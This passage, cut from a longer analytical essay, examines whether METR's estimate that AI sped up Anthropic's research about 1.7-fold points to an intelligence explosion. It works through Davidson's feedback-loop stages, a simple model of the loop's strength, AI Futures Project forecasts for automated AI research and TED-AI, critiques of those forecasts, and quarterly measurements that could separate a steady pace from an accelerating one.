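None of these is conclusive alone, because a surge in experiment compute, for example, could be a response to better agents. A company could separate the effects of agents and compute by keeping some teams on last year's agents for a few months, with the same chips as everyone else, and comparing how much their methods improve. This could set back a company in a race, but it would let the company measure AI's contribution directly instead of inferring it from the trend.

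## Whether faster progress would keep accelerating

If METR's estimates are right, AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. That would support the third step of the premise at one company, but an intelligence explosion needs the pace to keep rising. That speedup could be the start of a continuing rise or all the acceleration that AI ever provides.

### Davidson's three stages

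Davidson distinguishes three stages in the feedback loop of AI improving itself on a fixed stock of compute. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort (labour and experiment compute combined), and more effort produces better models.

METR's report most changed his view of how much labour better models supply. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of index points in one year, and research labour apparently grew far more than he would have expected from that gain.

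Davidson changed his view only slightly on whether extra labour raises total effort. The doubling in pace came without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But he finds more moderate views more likely, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace, and a company at twice its old pace hasn't tested such a limit. Progress might also slow if training runs stopped growing, because some algorithms help only at large scale. METR found no significant bottleneck over the next year, but Davidson gives this only a little weight.

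Davidson became a little more optimistic about the last stage, from effort to better models. Factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, so a given amount of effort may produce more progress than he had thought. He adds that anyone who doubts AI supplied much extra labour should revise this stage upwards by more, because something else must then explain the faster pace. He allows an exception if hiring or experiment compute also surged, and Tadepalli thinks experiment compute did. Another exception would be a temporary gain. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its research was unusually productive for a while, which is weak evidence of how productive it will be in 2027.

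Overall, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

### How progress could double and then hold steady

The strength of the whole loop is the product of its three stages. Call it G, the amount of further progress that each unit of progress brings about through AI's help with research. Suppose people and ordinary growth in computing power would produce one unit of progress a year. The better models then add G units, those improvements add G² more, and so on. If G is below 1, the additions shrink and the pace settles at

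1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G)

times its old value.

| G | Pace once it has settled |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times the old pace |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | never settles |

Permanently doubling the speed of progress therefore takes a loop only half as strong as an explosion would need. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest a loop of about that strength. They inferred a speedup per index point from Anthropic's staff survey that was a little under 60% of what a self-sustaining loop needs, though they thought this estimate was too high. A G of that size would make progress somewhat more than twice as fast and keep it there.

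METR's figures are consistent with progress either settling at a faster pace or continuing to accelerate. A loop with a G of about 0.4 would settle at 1.7 times the old pace, but a loop with a G above 1 would also pass through 1.7 as it accelerated.

G rises as AI takes over more kinds of research work, because each improvement then speeds up more of the research. It falls if experiments have to wait for chips or if the remaining ideas become much harder to find. Progress could therefore accelerate for a year and then level off at a faster pace. Davidson stresses that automating AI R&D would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. With a G of 0.9, a company would make a decade's progress every year without an explosion in the strict sense.

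Rising uplift doesn't necessarily mean accelerating progress, because a faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff could report an uplift of 10 times this year and 20 times next year while progress continued at the same rate. Cotra nevertheless expects better models to speed researchers up further by default. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

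### The August forecast

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before taking it over. In December 2025 it forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than it had with its earlier model, largely because it now expected smaller speedups before then.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted an alternative to METR's time horizons because nobody knew what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to forecast the Automated Coder, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

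An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simplest uplift model assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is today's coding uplift, t is the time from now and d is the time the uplift's excess over 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

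The doubling time was especially uncertain. Reported uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same formula gives November 2027.

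For the revenue forecast, the group fitted a curve to past data, in which the leading company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 index points. They then guessed what a company's revenue would be when it reached full coding automation. The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But all three relied on the same people's guesses about what full automation would look like, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be.

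After other adjustments, the median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### What changed in November

Less than three months later, everyone who wrote the November update thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's assessment as the biggest reason. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, since his August median for the Automated Coder was in 2030.

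They began with a 1.7-fold speedup, which is what METR's doubling implies if AI caused 80% of that doubling. In August, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive.

The August guesses help explain the surprise. Kokotajlo's medians imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by November. But under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to do all their work, not just coding, about 3.7 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula differs from the group's own model, but the gap between 2.5 and 3.7 is large. The group looked for faults in its model and reached no firm conclusion.

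Lifland and colleagues also say that AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account of the update, they used their model to reproduce the scenario's rough trend, which reached 1.7 around April 2027.

A simpler comparison makes real progress look roughly on schedule. The multiplier in *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, and would pass 2.4 in the autumn of 2026. The two comparisons probably differ because of training time. As 凤凰网 explains, a better algorithm improves a company's models only after the company has used it in a training run, so faster research speeds up model improvement only after a delay. METR measured finished models, which makes April the fairer comparison, but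 the five-month lead depends on how long a delay the group's model assumes.

Being ahead of the scenario's schedule at this point also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, as an explosion requires. The scenario's multiplier reaches about 50 in September 2027, so a company whose pace levelled off at 1.7 would have been ahead of schedule in November 2026 but far behind it a year later.

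### The methods behind the 2027 dates

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
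| Use Davidson's simple model of an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Projecting taste, labour uplift and automation levels forward doesn't require feedback. The taste method, for example, assumes that progress continues at its recent pace with no further acceleration from automation, and still puts the milestone in 2027. So someone could accept either this forecast or the fourth step without accepting the other.

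The taste forecast depends on how good AI's research taste already is, which TasteVal measured only on small tasks with clear scores.

Staff reports give the latest date, mid-2028. The authors think these reports may exaggerate the gain, which would push the date later still. But they also think exponential growth may be too conservative an assumption.

The method based on uplift per index point comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. It estimates how much more each additional point speeds up software research, and assumes that this amount keeps growing steadily. The July date depends on the assumption that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, and the December date depends on the staff reports being accurate. A growing effect per point could raise G above 1, but that growth is partly inferred from METR's estimate of the pace. Davidson's model can't show that an explosion will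 happen, because the forecast assumes one.

The February date comes from a different procedure. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different assumptions about, for example, research taste and the value of extra labour. The group discarded the runs that didn't match the 1.7 estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further.

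Discarding model runs that don't match new evidence is reasonable if the model is sound and the evidence is accurate. But the group's model gave the observed figure less than a 4% chance, so the model may be missing something or the figure may be wrong, and discarding runs corrects neither problem. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, well below that figure.

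The forecast also depends on how quickly the acceleration arrived. It moved later when the group added the requirement that AI's contribution had been 1.2 in May, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been speeding up even faster than that six-month rise.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone arrives. The formula for G is similarly sensitive near 1. Raising G from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the settled pace, and raising it to 1 removes the limit.

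### From AI research to every other field

The November update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as further progress in AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer.

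Tadepalli objects that this assumption is the main point in dispute. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that AI may automate AI research, but think the next step depends on things outside the laboratory, especially data from other fields. An AI researcher can often test a change to a training method within hours, but a system learning to plan hospital care or run a company might have to wait months or years to find out whether a decision was good. Much of what experts know in such fields was also never written down.

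He finds this bottleneck generally plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. He is more confident, and right, that METR's report provides no evidence either way, because METR studied how AI speeds up AI research. If someone believed before November that progress would stall between automated AI research and general superintelligence, METR's findings give them no reason to change their mind. The findings do suggest that the question may be settled sooner.

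Mowshowitz answers, as forecasters usually do, that a Superhuman AI Researcher could quickly build the better systems needed to reach TED-AI. The argument is most convincing for skills that a system could learn from less data with better algorithms. People become experts after seeing far less text than a language model does, so such algorithms may exist, and finding them is a problem in AI research. But even a system that learns efficiently would have to wait for feedback that takes years to arrive.

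The forecasters have partly conceded the point. In August, Lifland noted that their model assumes data improves in step with algorithms, and guessed that modeling data separately would lengthen the timelines somewhat. Halstead required the step from an Automated Coder to TED-AI to take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model leaves out. The group also changed the model to include the time it takes to train new systems with better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

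These delays matter a great deal for the November forecast. Most of the methods put a Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, which leaves less than six months before 2028 for AI to go from doing the best AI research to doing the best work in virtually every field. A 50% chance of TED-AI by then therefore depends on either an early Superhuman AI Researcher or very fast progress after it. If gathering data took several more years, the TED-AI forecast would be badly wrong even if most of the argument about AI research held.

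### What quarterly measurements could show

Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's account of METR's chart. That is roughly four points a quarter before and seven after. The table shows how the next four quarters might look in three cases. In the fading case, the extra pace halves every six months. In the accelerating case, the pace doubles each year.

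| Points gained | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extra pace fades | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 21 |
| The faster pace holds | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Progress keeps accelerating | 8.6 | 10.3 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 46 |

After one quarter, an observer could hardly tell a steady pace from an accelerating one, because the two would differ by little more than a point, and scores on Epoch AI's similar public index are typically uncertain by two or three points. The gap would be between four and five points after two quarters and about nine after three, which is probably enough to tell them apart. Three quarters from November 2026 would be around August 2027, after the earliest of the group's forecast dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

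The gains will also be less regular than in the table, because most of a quarter's progress may come from a single model. An apparent acceleration over two quarters could be due to one large model being released early, and a slow quarter could mean the next model is still in training.

Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI was improving itself on fixed hardware, because companies are also buying more chips. To test for this, Anthropic would have to track how much compute it needs to train a model to a given level of ability and how much it uses for experiments. If the training compute needed kept halving in less and less time while experiment compute grew no faster than usual, that would be strong evidence for an intelligence explosion driven by software. If the halvings sped up only when the company provided more chips for experiments, progress would still be limited by hardware.

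Outsiders can use release dates as a cruder test. 凤凰网 suggests watching whether AI's help lets a company release its next model sooner, and whether that stronger model then shortens the following cycle. A single shorter cycle could come from reorganising the work or getting chips earlier. Several successively shorter cycles, with gains at least as large each time, would be harder to explain that way. Cycles can't shrink indefinitely unless training runs also get shorter. Once cycles stop shrinking, progress can accelerate only if each model improves by more than the last one did.
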